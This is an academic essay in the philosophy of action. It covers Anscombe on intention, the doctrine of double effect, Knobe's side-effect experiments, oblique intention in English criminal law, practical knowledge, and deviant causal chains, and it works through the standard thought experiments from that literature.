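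The dispute depends on what intentions are for. Bratman thinks of them as plans that help us coordinate our acts over time, and a plan to hit both targets would be useless to anyone deciding what to do next. This is a good reason to have a word for plans, but not obviously a reason to deny that the man at the controls intended to hit what he hit. The video games probably don't refute the Simple View, but its defenders still have to explain the case of the pump.

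### Two bombers

It matters a good deal in ethics whether intending a harm differs from foreseeing it. In the usual example, a terror bomber drops his bombs on civilians to frighten their government into surrender. A tactical bomber drops his on a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians next door. Many people think the tactical bomber's raid might be permissible in a just war but the terror bomber's is not.

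The doctrine of double effect is meant to explain why. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or as a means. Defenders usually add that the harm must not be out of proportion to the good.

Anscombe's interest in this was not only theoretical. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rachael Wiseman argues that *Intention* came out of this dispute and others like it. In her pamphlet against the degree, which God and the Good Life reprints in part, Anscombe says that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Truman's decision was a clear case, because the deaths in the two cities were meant to end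 the war.

Anscombe did not think that killing innocent people was always murder. Someone who attacks dockyards and munitions factories as carefully as he can will certainly kill some innocent people, but that does not make him a murderer, although being unscrupulous about the risks would. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* connects this with her belief in absolute prohibitions. People can obey a rule against ever aiming at an innocent death, whereas a rule against ever causing one, even as a side effect, would forbid nearly everything in war and a good deal in peace.

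But the doctrine doesn't help the indifferent man at the pump much, because even if the deaths are only a side effect for him, his wages are not a good enough reason to let them happen.

### What the terror bomber needs

Jonathan Bennett raised what philosophers call the problem of "closeness" for the doctrine of double effect. The terror bomber wants the enemy government to believe that its citizens are dead. It would suit him just as well if they only appeared to be dead until the war was over and then turned out to be alive. So he can say that their deaths are not part of his plan, but a side effect of making them look dead, because killing them is the only way he knows to do that.

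Nobody finds this excuse convincing, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If we say he can't disown the deaths because they are too close to what he intends, we have to say how close is too close. The civilians live next door to the factory, so their deaths are also very close to the explosion that the tactical bomber intends.

Some defenders of the doctrine have suggested that a harm is too close to what the agent intends when it consists in what he intends, rather than merely resulting from it. A man who intends to blow somebody to pieces can't say he did not intend to kill him, because being blown to pieces is a way of being dead. This deals with many examples, but not obviously with Bennett's, because looking dead is not a way of being dead.

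We might also ask the terror bomber Anscombe's question, why he is killing those people. He can reply that it will make them look dead and so frighten their government. He kills them *in order to* make them look dead, just as the man at the pump fills the cistern in order to poison the household. The tactical bomber has no such answer, because killing the people next door does nothing to destroy the factory. Bennett could insist that the terror bomber bombs people in order to make them look dead, and that the killing accompanies the bombing. This does not seem very plausible, since the bombs make people look dead by killing them, but it shows how much depends on how we describe the steps.

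Warren Quinn's 1989 reply is probably the best, because it works even if the terror bomber intends no deaths. Quinn asks whether the agent means to involve the victims in something that serves his purpose and that he knows will harm them. The terror bomber needs his bombs to hit the civilians, so he is using them even if he would be happy for them to recover afterwards. The tactical bomber doesn't need anything to happen to the people who live near the factory, and his raid would go just as well if they were all away.

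Quinn's version holds that it is especially bad to make use of people in a way that harms them, and gives up the claim that it is especially bad to intend harm. It also covers cases that seem less grave than murder. A man who shoves a stranger aside to clear a path for a stretcher, knowing that she will fall and break her wrist, intends to do something to her for his own purposes, and she gets hurt because of it. Quinn would have to say that this is harder to justify than letting the stretcher knock her over, and perhaps it is, slightly.

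### The chairman who did not care about the environment

Philosophers on both sides of the argument about the indifferent pumper appeal to what it is natural to say about him. Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, suggests that what it is natural to say depends on something other than the man's state of mind.

Knobe approached 78 people in a public park in Manhattan and gave each one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme will help the environment, which the chairman doesn't care about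 either.

Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when he replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who sends his men to a hill and doesn't care whether this puts them in the line of fire or takes them out of it.

The result has held up very well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 participants in many countries. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was about 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help, one of the largest effects in the project. Other researchers have found the same asymmetry in preschool children.

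If the water had contained a vitamin instead of poison, and the man at the pump had known and not cared, most people would presumably deny that he improved the household's health intentionally. The feeling that he poisons the household intentionally may therefore come from the fact that poisoning people is bad, so it is risky to rest an argument against the Simple View on that feeling.

Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of our ordinary concept of doing something intentionally. Others think that it interferes with how people apply that concept. On one such explanation, people want to blame the chairman and say whatever seems to support the blame. On another, they worry that saying "He didn't do it intentionally" will seem to excuse him. A later version of the experiment raises some difficulty for both explanations, because far fewer people agreed that it was the chairman's *intention*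 to harm the environment. If people only wanted to condemn him, they could have done so with that word too. The finding also gives some support to Harman and Bratman, because it suggests that ordinary speakers distinguish what someone does intentionally from what he intends.

Edouard Machery argued that morality has nothing to do with it. *The free cup and the extra dollar* (2011) describes his two stories about a thirsty man called Joe, who orders the biggest smoothie in the shop. In one story the smoothie comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other it costs a dollar more than it used to. Both times, Joe says he doesn't care and just wants the biggest smoothie. Most people think he paid the extra dollar intentionally but did not obtain the cup intentionally, although neither is a moral matter. Machery proposes that people see the dollar as a cost Joe accepts to get a benefit, and that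 they see harm to the environment in the same way.

This comparison is flawed because the dollar is a means, not a side effect. Joe hands it over in order to get the drink, so on Anscombe's test he pays it intentionally for the ordinary reason. The chairman, by contrast, does not harm the environment in order to make money.

Richard Holton's explanation fits the results better. He thinks we violate a norm intentionally if we knowingly violate it, but follow it intentionally only if it guides what we do. On this view, the chairman intentionally broke a norm about the environment because he knew he was breaking it. When his programme helped the environment, no norm was guiding him, so he didn't help intentionally. This also explains another of Knobe's findings, in which an executive in Nazi Germany knowingly breaks a racial law for the sake of profit. People say he broke it intentionally, even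 though they presumably think it was a good law to break.

If Holton is right, people who say the indifferent man poisons the household intentionally need not disagree with Anscombe about what he was aiming at. They may mean that he knew he had a reason to stop and went on pumping.

### Direct and oblique intention

*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on the criminal law, starts from the same distinction as Anscombe, between the effects an agent acts to bring about and those she merely expects. Lawyers call the first direct intention. When an agent foresees that a result will follow but does not aim at it, they call it oblique intention, a term from Jeremy Bentham. The standard example of oblique intention is a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on his cargo, but would be delighted if the passengers all survived.

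In England a killer is guilty of murder only if he intended to kill someone or to cause serious injury. The leading case on oblique intention is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Woollin lost his temper with his three-month-old son and threw him across the room onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the necessary intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

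The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They held that a substantial risk was not enough, because that test would blur the line between intention and recklessness. When a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this.

The man with the bomb meets this condition, but the jury does not have to convict him. The Lords said that jurors are "entitled to find" intention in such a case, and in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) the Court of Appeal treated this as a rule of evidence rather than a definition of intention. Critics complain that if foresight is only evidence, nobody has told the jury what it is evidence of. On Anscombe's view it would have to be evidence that the man was aiming at the deaths, and everybody agrees that he was not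 aiming at them.

An English jury could find that the pumper who only wanted his pay intended the deaths, provided that they really were virtually certain and he believed what the poisoner had told him. If he thought the story about the poison was probably nonsense and went on pumping anyway, he was at most reckless, and the charge would be manslaughter.

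## The shopper and the detective: knowing what one does and knowing what happens

The man at the pump knows that he is filling the cistern. A neighbour watching from a window knows this too, and may well have the better view. Yet many philosophers think the man is closer to his own pumping than anyone can be to a fact they merely know about. Anscombe says that the man has practical knowledge, while the neighbour has speculative knowledge, which must match facts that are already there.

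In *Intention*, Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both do their jobs properly, the two lists will match at the end. But suppose the shopping list says "butter" and the man buys margarine. His mistake is in what he bought, so he can't correct it by changing the list to "margarine". If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he can correct it by changing the word.

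Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If a belief or record doesn't match the facts, it is at fault, but if someone's act doesn't match his intention, the fault is in the act. Not every mismatch is a mistake, though. Schwenkler points out in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* that the shop may have run out of butter, or the man may have decided it wasn't worth the money. Anscombe also describes someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. What he said was false, but she follows a remark by Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus and places the mistake in the performance, not the judgement.

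Anscombe's shopping list example shows that directing is different from recording, but a list can set the standard for what somebody does without giving anybody knowledge of what he does. Anscombe says that the list has the same relation to the purchases whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. If his wife wrote it and stayed at home, she doesn't know what he is buying. So Anscombe still has to show that the shopper's knowledge of what he is buying resembles his list more than the detective's notebook.

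She draws a similar contrast between "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Wittgenstein's speaker with the two powders made one statement of each kind. A lovely evening is a good reason to take a walk but poor evidence that one will happen. The same words can be used either way, so a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be estimating her chances or announcing a plan.

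### Knowing in advance

Suppose the detective has followed the shopper for so many years that he can write down on Monday what the shopper will buy on Tuesday. The detective's list now comes before the purchases, just as the shopper's own list does. But if the shopper buys something else, the detective has still predicted wrongly, and the shopper has done nothing wrong by buying it.

Christian philosophers had a special reason to think about such cases, because they believed that God knows in advance everything people will do, including their sins. In *On Free Choice of the Will*, Augustine compares foreknowledge with memory. Remembering something does not force it to have happened, and people remember many things they did not do. God foreknows everything he will do, but he is not the author of everything he foreknows. Boethius, in *The Consolation of Philosophy*, compares God's knowledge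 with eyesight. Someone who sees a man walking and the sun rising at the same moment does not make either event necessary by seeing it, and he can tell that only the walking is voluntary.

These comparisons make it plausible that knowing about an act, even long beforehand and with certainty, does not make it the knower's own act. They do not settle whether anyone can act differently from how God foresees.

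Augustine described God's knowledge of what he creates very differently. In a passage from *On the Trinity* that Schwenkler quotes, he says that creatures exist because God knows them, not the other way around. Ibn Rushd likewise wrote that our knowledge of a thing is an effect of the thing, while God's knowledge is its cause. So Augustine's God knows the sinner as the sinner's maker, but knows the sin without being its author.

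### The cause of what it understands

Thomas Aquinas developed this idea, and Anscombe took from him the phrase "the cause of what it understands", which she applies to practical knowledge. Speculative knowledge, by contrast, comes from the things that the knower knows about. Aquinas wanted to explain how God can know anything, when knowing usually means taking something in from outside and God depends on nothing outside himself. He answered that God knows things by knowing what he has the power to make. He compared God to an architect, whose knowledge comes before the house, while other people get their knowledge from the house once it is there.

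According to Aquinas, knowledge may be practical because it concerns something the knower can produce, because it concerns how to produce it, or because its purpose is to produce it. Builders who work out how a house could be built, purely out of curiosity, know how to produce something but aren't trying to produce it. Anscombe describes a man who slides down a bank after somebody pushes him, and who could stop himself but enjoys the ride. He knows about the slide and it is in his power, but it isn't something he is doing.

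Anscombe's purest example of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, treats this example as Anscombe's definition of practical knowledge. The man must settle everything in the right order, foundations before roof, and he needs a superhuman imagination to keep track of it all. Workmen carry the doors and pillars, but on Özaltun's reading the director is the agent of the building because he settles what to do next.

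The example is less helpful than it looks. If the workmen have gone home, the director knows nothing about any building. Even with a superhuman imagination, he has knowledge only if the workmen are doing as he says, and he needs some reason to rely on that. Anscombe calls the case very improbable.

Her word "cause" also needs explaining. An efficient cause sets something going, as the blow of an axe makes a tree fall. Thomas Hobbes thought voluntary movement was caused in this way, beginning with a thought of where to go or what to do. But Aristotle also recognised formal causes, which make a thing the kind of thing it is. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, argues that Anscombe meant a formal cause, and many recent readers agree.

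Schwenkler illustrates the formal reading with a woman called Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Without her understanding of what she is doing, nothing would connect the egg, the soufflé and the breakfast as means and ends. Someone making the same movements could be making an omelette, or lunch. Anscombe compares this to chalk marks on a blackboard, which are a word only because they mean something.

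But this can't be all that "cause" means. Anscombe had seen notes of a lecture in which Wittgenstein imagined leaves blowing about in the wind and saying, "Now I'll go this way ... now I'll go that way." The leaves may think of their movements as means to an end, but they are not acting, because the wind would move them in the same way whatever they thought. Schwenkler concludes that an agent's knowledge must also guide her movements. If the shopper realises that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and looks for the butter. Someone who had picked up a packet just to see what it was would only change his mind about what it was.

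This seems right, and it makes the two readings less opposed than their defenders sometimes suggest. Vashti's movements count as making a soufflé because of her understanding, but that understanding could hardly make them count as this if it had no effect on her hands.

### Three senses of "closer"

The claim that an agent is closer to her act than a knower is to a fact can therefore mean different things.

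It may be a causal claim, that the agent's thought helps to produce the act, whereas the detective's thoughts put nothing in the basket. This is true, but helping to produce something by thinking is not enough to make someone its agent. A shy man may blush more deeply because he knows he is blushing, but he does not blush on purpose.

It may also be the constitutive claim that the act would not be the act it is without the agent's knowledge of it. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell gives the example of drinking her own coffee, which she would not be doing intentionally if she thought the cup was someone else's. The shy man's blush, however, would still be a blush if he knew nothing about it.

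Finally, the claim may be about answerability. Richard Moran observes in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person normally answers the question whether he believes something by considering whether it is true, without examining himself. He thinks we normally answer questions about what we are intentionally doing in a similar way, by considering our reasons for doing it. If a man treated it as an open question whether his deliberation would determine what he did, there would be no point in his deliberating. Moran allows for exceptions such as compulsions, where a person has to wait and see what he will do.

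Answerability in this sense differs from blame. The pumper who only wants his pay may be to blame for the deaths, but his reasons are reasons for filling the cistern. The detective may also have an excellent theory about why the shopper buys butter, but he defends it with evidence, while the shopper has to say what is good about buying butter, or at least that he felt like it.

### Ten carbon copies

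In Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe, a man writing on a stack of carbon paper presses hard to make ten legible copies. He can't tell whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he isn't at all confident that it is. Davidson says that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally but doesn't know it. He knows only that he is trying. Özaltun reports that this objection was so influential that philosophers gave up for a while on trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

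Michael Thompson replied that the man is in the middle of an act. Ordinarily, someone who wants ten copies writes, looks through the stack, takes out the sheets that worked and starts again with the rest. Even if he needs five rounds, he is making ten copies the whole time, and knows it. Thompson relies on the way we talk about acts in progress. If a bus hits a woman halfway across the street, she was crossing the street even though she never reached the other side. So a person can doubt that he will finish without doubting what he is doing.

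This is a good reply for Thompson's version of the case, in which the man has a chance to check. But suppose he has to post the stack without looking at it. Then whether he is making ten copies depends on whether the pressure is getting through, which he doesn't know.

A person can also set out to do something and not be doing it. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, takes an example from Kevin Falvey, who is sympathetic to Anscombe. If Falvey puts the kettle on and a phone call interrupts him, he was making tea, but if the stove turns out not to work, he was only trying to make tea. Schwenkler adds that a man who means to paint a wall yellow but has picked up white paint by mistake is not painting it yellow.

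Perhaps the clearest case of doing something intentionally without knowing that one is doing it comes from Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis's *Essentially Intentional Action*. Someone whose house has run out of water goes out on a pitch-black night and works the pump. Her landlord, who often lies, said the pump was working, and it happens to be. She is replenishing the water supply intentionally, but she does not know that the pump works, so she does not know that she is replenishing anything. The fact that her act is still in progress doesn't give her this knowledge, because with a broken pump it could not even have started.

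In a similar case from Schwenkler, the man with the poison could easily have gone to an identical pump that supplies a different house, but he noticed only the right one and set to work. One might object that the more he depends on luck, the less intentional the poisoning is. Schwenkler replies that intentional action requires less reliability than knowledge does. The presence of another pump nearby would certainly be a poor reason to deny that the poisoning was intentional.

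Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, compare several versions of the principle that intentional action requires knowledge. Romy Vekony, Alfred Mele and David Rose tested a generous version, on which the agent need only know or be aware of what she is doing. They gave people with no special training in philosophy stories about skilled and habitual acts. For various stories, most participants said that the agent was doing something intentionally without knowing or being aware of it. The chairman experiments give reason for caution about relying heavily on what people call "intentional", but these answers agree with the verdict on the pump in the dark.

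None of this affects the causal claim or answerability. The man with the carbon paper still presses hard because he wants ten copies. He can say why he is pressing so hard, and if the bottom sheet is blank, he has made a mistake in pressing. But the constitutive claim needs to change, because he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. His intention, or his idea of what he is doing, may still be what makes this an intentional making of ten copies, but his knowledge can't be.

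### The man who falls asleep at the pump

Someone might still suspect that Davidson's case is too odd to refute a general principle. Piñeros Glasscock's *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* offers an argument that does not rely on odd cases, adapted from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it always knows, or can know, that she is. Feeling cold seems to be an example. Williamson argues that hardly anything is luminous, because a person may go from freezing at dawn to warm at noon so gradually that she can't always tell when she has stopped feeling cold.

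We can apply the argument to a man who pumps through the night and very gradually falls asleep while his arm goes on moving. At midnight he is pumping intentionally. By four o'clock he is asleep, and not doing anything intentionally. Divide the time between into moments so short that he cannot tell any moment from the next. Then consider two principles:

1. If he is pumping intentionally at one moment, he knows at that moment that he is.
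2. If he knows this at one moment, he is still pumping intentionally at the next.

The first principle is that intentional action is luminous. The second follows from the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If his belief would have been false in a situation he couldn't tell apart from his own, he was merely lucky to be right. But together the two principles imply that if he is pumping intentionally at midnight, he knows it, so he is still pumping intentionally a moment later, and he knows that too. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that he is pumping intentionally while fast asleep. At least one of the principles must therefore be false, and Piñeros Glasscock rejects the first.

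*Comment on action and luminosity* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2018) questions Williamson's apparent assumption that finding out whether something is true does not affect whether it is true. This assumption is reasonable for most facts, but it may not hold for intentional acts if practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. Perhaps the man's pumping stops being intentional at exactly the moment he stops knowing that it is. In that case, there is no later moment at which he still believes, falsely, that it is intentional, and no reason to say that he was merely lucky just before.

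This reply is better than it may first seem, because the second principle is much less obvious for something that depends on the man's own awareness of it. But the reply requires his knowledge to make the act intentional, and the woman at the pump in the dark acts intentionally without such knowledge. So it will probably persuade only people who already have another answer to her case.

In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese defend a weaker principle that escapes the argument. Under this principle, someone who is pumping intentionally must know that he is pumping, but need not know that he is doing it intentionally. At the last moment before he falls asleep, the man may know that he is pumping, and this knowledge has its margin for error because he is still pumping a moment later, in his sleep.

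The difficulty is that some acts may be essentially intentional, meaning that nobody can do them unintentionally. Lying seems to be one. A man who tells his wife that her keys are on the table, and is honestly mistaken, has not lied. If all lying is intentional, the weaker principle implies that everyone who is lying knows that he is lying. Lying would then be luminous, and Williamson's argument would apply to it.

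Beddor and Pavese respond by denying that any acts are essentially intentional. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis think this is the wrong thing to give up. A person who meant to be walking can say she had no idea she was walking so slowly, but it would be bizarre for her to say she had no idea she was walking *intentionally*. So walking intentionally seems to be something that nobody does unintentionally. They also consider someone who tries to insult an enemy by holding up a sign in Japanese, which she can't read. The sign says "thank you". In one sense she has thanked him, but she can truthfully say that she wasn't thanking him, and in that stronger sense thanking has to be intentional.

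They conclude that we should keep essentially intentional acts and abandon even the weaker principle about knowledge. This seems to give up less, since the case of the pump in the dark already counts against that principle. Abandoning it need not make an agent's knowledge of her acts a coincidence. Piñeros Glasscock agrees with the principle's defenders that there is a non-accidental connection between acting intentionally and knowing what one is doing, and denies only that the connection is necessary.

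### Intending and believing

Sarah Paul, who described the two gardeners, has a simple explanation for the non-accidental connection. According to Schwenkler, she thinks that we infer, often unconsciously, what we are doing from what we intend. The shopper knows that he intends to buy butter, and he has evidence that nothing will stop him and that he usually does what he intends. So he concludes that he is buying butter.

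This fits the carbon copier well, since he knows what he intends but lacks the evidence about the paper he needs to draw the conclusion. But it may also make agents' knowledge of their own acts much less special, because if the detective stole the shopping list and knew the man's habits, he could draw the same conclusion from the same premises.

But the detective would have learned of the man's intention from evidence, whereas the man would have learned of it by deciding to buy butter. If someone asks the man whether he still intends to buy it, he will think about butter, and perhaps about his cholesterol, but he won't look for evidence about himself. So even if Paul is right about how we know our acts, we still have the kind of closeness to our intentions that Moran describes.

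David Velleman and Kieran Setiya do without the inference by treating intention as a kind of belief, or as partly a belief. On Setiya's view, to intend to buy butter is partly to believe that one is buying it or will buy it. The belief does not rest on evidence that it is true. The man may form it because he knows how to buy butter and knows that he will buy it if he intends to.

The carbon copier is a problem for this view, because he seems to intend to make ten copies without believing he will. A defender could say that he intends only to try, but he is aiming at ten copies and will be annoyed if he gets nine. Schwenkler objects that people with the right skills sometimes fail. A competent painter may know how to get a perfectly uniform shade of yellow and believe she is getting it, yet have to look at the wall to know that she is.

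Campbell, by contrast, suggests that practical knowledge rests on intention in the way that speculative knowledge rests on belief, so it need not involve belief at all. This makes good sense of the shopping list, because intentions, unlike beliefs, set a standard for what we do. It also explains why someone who knowingly sloshes coffee out of her cup while drinking it may have practical knowledge only of the drinking, since she doesn't intend the sloshing. To allow for knowledge without belief, Campbell adopts Hyman's view that knowledge is an ability to use a fact as a reason. Belief ordinarily gives us that ability, but she thinks intention can too.

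The proposal is attractive, but intentions often fail and sometimes succeed by luck. The man who happened to choose the right pump has the right intention and gets the right result, so Campbell still has to explain why the man doesn't know that he is filling the party chiefs' cistern.

Newstead gives a reason to expect such cases not to be typical. Anscombe says that it must be a rare exception for someone to be wrong about what he is doing under its more immediate descriptions. If a person's supposed intentions to raise his arm hardly ever led to his arm going up, we would have no reason to call them intentions to raise his arm. This may be right about raising an arm, but it is less convincing about making ten carbon copies, since people can intend difficult things and fail at them nearly every time.

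### Looking at what one is doing

Anscombe held that agents know without observation what they are intentionally doing. She saw the problem with this herself. A man painting a wall yellow is changing the colour of something outside his body, and it is hard to believe that he knows this without looking.

Anscombe's defence begins with a woman who opens a window and unintentionally throws a spot of light on the wall. When asked what she is doing to make that noise, she says, "Opening the window," without first looking to see what her body is bringing about. But if asked what she is doing to make the light appear, she has to work out that opening the window does it. Anscombe concedes that we use our eyes constantly when we act, but says they are only an aid, since a person can write with her eyes shut, though less neatly.

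Newstead argues that a writer's feeling of her moving hand can't fully explain how she knows what she is doing, because signals from the muscles take about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, and a teacher may know what she is going to write on the board before she picks up the chalk. She also couldn't learn from muscle signals why she was writing it. Experiments also show that the feeling of acting can be wrong. But the teacher cannot know from her plan that the chalk is leaving a mark.

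Li (2026), in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, tries to give observation a larger role without treating agents as spectators of their own actions. Li distinguishes three possible roles: observation might enable us to act, as a lamp enables us to read; it might be our evidence for what we are doing; or it might be part of practical knowledge itself. Anscombe accepts that observation can enable us to act. Li agrees with her that it isn't our evidence, but claims that it is part of what we know when we know what we are doing.

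The proposal builds on a 2024 paper by Adrian Haddock. According to Haddock, someone who rings a bell on purpose is aware of himself and the bell together, and perceives the bell as an agent does, not as a bystander does. People don't normally find out that they are ringing a bell by noticing that somebody is ringing it and then realising that they are that person. Li explains Haddock's idea using Jean-Paul Sartre's view that we see things in terms of what we might do with them, so that a man in a hurry sees a tram as something he has to catch. Similarly, a person writing sees the edge of the paper as a barrier and adjusts the next word to fit.

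This describes writing more accurately than Anscombe does, because the writer's eyes guide her hand as well as check the result. But seeing what to do is different from knowing that one is doing it. A man can see the tram as something he has to catch and still stand on the pavement while it leaves. Someone who sees a window as something to open does not yet know that it is opening.

Li also thinks that treating observation as evidence about one's own act means taking a spectator's view of it, but a last case from Schwenkler suggests otherwise. The man who wants to poison the party chiefs knows that the pipe from his pump often breaks, so he has a device that measures the poison in their water. He knows that he is poisoning the supply by seeing the level rise as he pumps. Anyone else who can read the device has the same evidence. But if the level stops rising, he will look for the leak or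 try another pump, whereas a detective reading the same device would only write down the number.

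## The climber who lets go: why the right mental cause is not enough

Anscombe thought that when we ask the man at the pump why he is pumping, we want a reason and not a cause. In the early 1960s many philosophers went further and denied that reasons could cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to change this view with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Ten years later, he described a climber whose case is still a problem for the theory that reasons are causes.

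### Two reasons for poisoning Charles

On Davidson's view, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believes that what he is doing is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls this pair of attitude and belief a primary reason. It need not be a good reason, even by the agent's own judgment. A man might have wanted all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally drink one, without ever thinking it worth doing.

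Most of Davidson's opponents could accept this much. They thought a reason explains an act by showing what the agent saw in it, or by fitting it into a pattern of rules and purposes. Davidson replied that someone can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without doing it for that reason.

Suppose you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to spare him the pain, but you also want him out of the way. Either desire, together with your belief about the poison, would make sense of the poisoning. But perhaps only one of them made you do it, and Davidson adds that you could be wrong about which. Both desires fit the act equally well, so fit alone can't distinguish the reason you acted on. Davidson concludes that a primary reason explains an act only if it causes the act.

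This is more of a challenge than a proof, because someone might explain "because" here in another way. Davidson admits this, and says his best argument is that nobody else has offered a satisfactory account of the connection.

### Melden's driver

A. I. Melden argued in 1961 that the connection between reason and act is too close to be causal. A driver raises his arm to signal a turn. He would not be signalling intentionally if he had no intention to signal, so the act and the intention are logically connected. But David Hume held that causes and effects are logically independent, so we can learn what causes what only from experience.

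Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. If one event caused another, we can describe the first as "the cause of the second", and it is then true by logic that the cause of the second event caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sunburn, which by definition is caused by the sun, but the sun still causes it.

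Another objection was that causes require laws, and there are no strict laws about what people do when they want something. Davidson agrees that there are none, but thinks the required law may use different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Similarly, the laws that cover a desire and an act might be laws of physics or neurology.

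These replies show that reasons could be causes, but not that we can define an intentional act as a movement with the right sort of cause. In 1963 Davidson was hopeful about finding such a definition.

### The rope and the pigs

The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the general form of such a definition roughly like this:

*A bodily movement is an intentional act if and only if mental states S1, …, Sn cause it.*

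Different causal theories choose different states. Davidson began with a desire and a belief, while most of his successors add an intention.

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. But his hold loosened because of the same want and belief that would have been his reason for letting go intentionally.

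Davidson takes his other case from Daniel Bennett. A man tries to kill someone by shooting him. The shot misses by a long way but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman pulled the trigger because he wanted the man dead and believed that the shot would kill him, and the man died as a result. But it would be odd to say that the gunman killed him intentionally.

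Both routes are deviant causal chains, but they go wrong in different places. The climber's goes wrong between his mind and his hand, so the loosening of his hold is not an act. The gunman pulls the trigger normally, and his chain goes wrong only outside his body. On Davidson's account of the accordion effect, the gunman did kill his victim, just as the naval officer who wanted tea did sink the *Bismarck*. The formula then wrongly implies that what the gunman did was intentional under the description "killing his victim". Alfred Mele and Paul Moser call the climber's case primary deviance and the gunman's secondary deviance.

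Neither case shows that there can be intentional acts without mental causes. They count only against the claim that mental causes are sufficient.

Adding another mental state to the list does not solve the problem. If we require that the climber's want and belief first make him want to loosen his hold, Davidson points out, we then have to ask how they caused this further want, and how it caused his hand to open. Adding an intention does not help either. In a version of the story in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), the climber forms the intention to let go, and this murderous intention unnerves her and makes her lose her grip.

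By 1978 Davidson was writing that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way". He added in a footnote that he had once believed he could define the right way without circularity.

### Shortening the chain

In the climber's case, nervousness comes between the wish and the movement. Mele proposed in 1992 that the intention must be the proximate cause of an intentional act, with nothing in between.

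If "something else" covers any event, this rules out the climber, but it also rules out everybody else, because nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and any movement of a limb. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a milder version, on which the intention must not work through some other *act*. This handles the woman who pushes her paralysed left arm with her right, because the push is an act. It doesn't handle the climber, because his nervousness isn't an act.

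The milder version may also exclude too much. Someone who raises her arm contracts her muscles, and contracting them may count as an act on Davidson's criterion, because it is intentional under the description "doing something that makes the arm go up". If so, ordinary arm-raising would fail the test even though the climber passes it.

Mele could answer that an act of raising an arm begins inside the body, before the muscles contract, and that the intention directly causes this first stage. Jennifer Hornsby and others think that acts begin there, with the agent's trying to move. But if the climber's intention had directly triggered a spasm in his hand, with no nervousness in between, he would still not have let go on purpose. We could say that a spasm does not begin with trying, but trying already seems to be a way of acting.

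### A stickier rope

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look at how the movement would have varied in different circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hand wider or shaken the rope off. If he had noticed that a safety latch still fastened the rope to his hips, he would have dealt with the latch. The nervous climber's hand would have opened in the same way whatever the rope was like.

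This comes much closer to what is wrong. Wittgenstein's leaves in the wind have the same defect as the nervous climber.

But a movement can be sensitive to a person's intention without being his act. Di Nucci describes a murderer called Ian, who shoots at Jen. When the bullet is halfway there, an invisible superhero takes hold of it and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. We can give the superhero a job on the mountain. The climber decides to let go, but his hand has seized up with cold. The superhero reads his mind and opens his fingers for him, taking care to open them wider if the rope is sticky. The movement now varies with the climber's intention as well as anyone could ask, but it seems to be the superhero who lets go of the rope. (Al-Ashʿari's God, who creates every human movement, raises the same doubt about all of our acts at once.)

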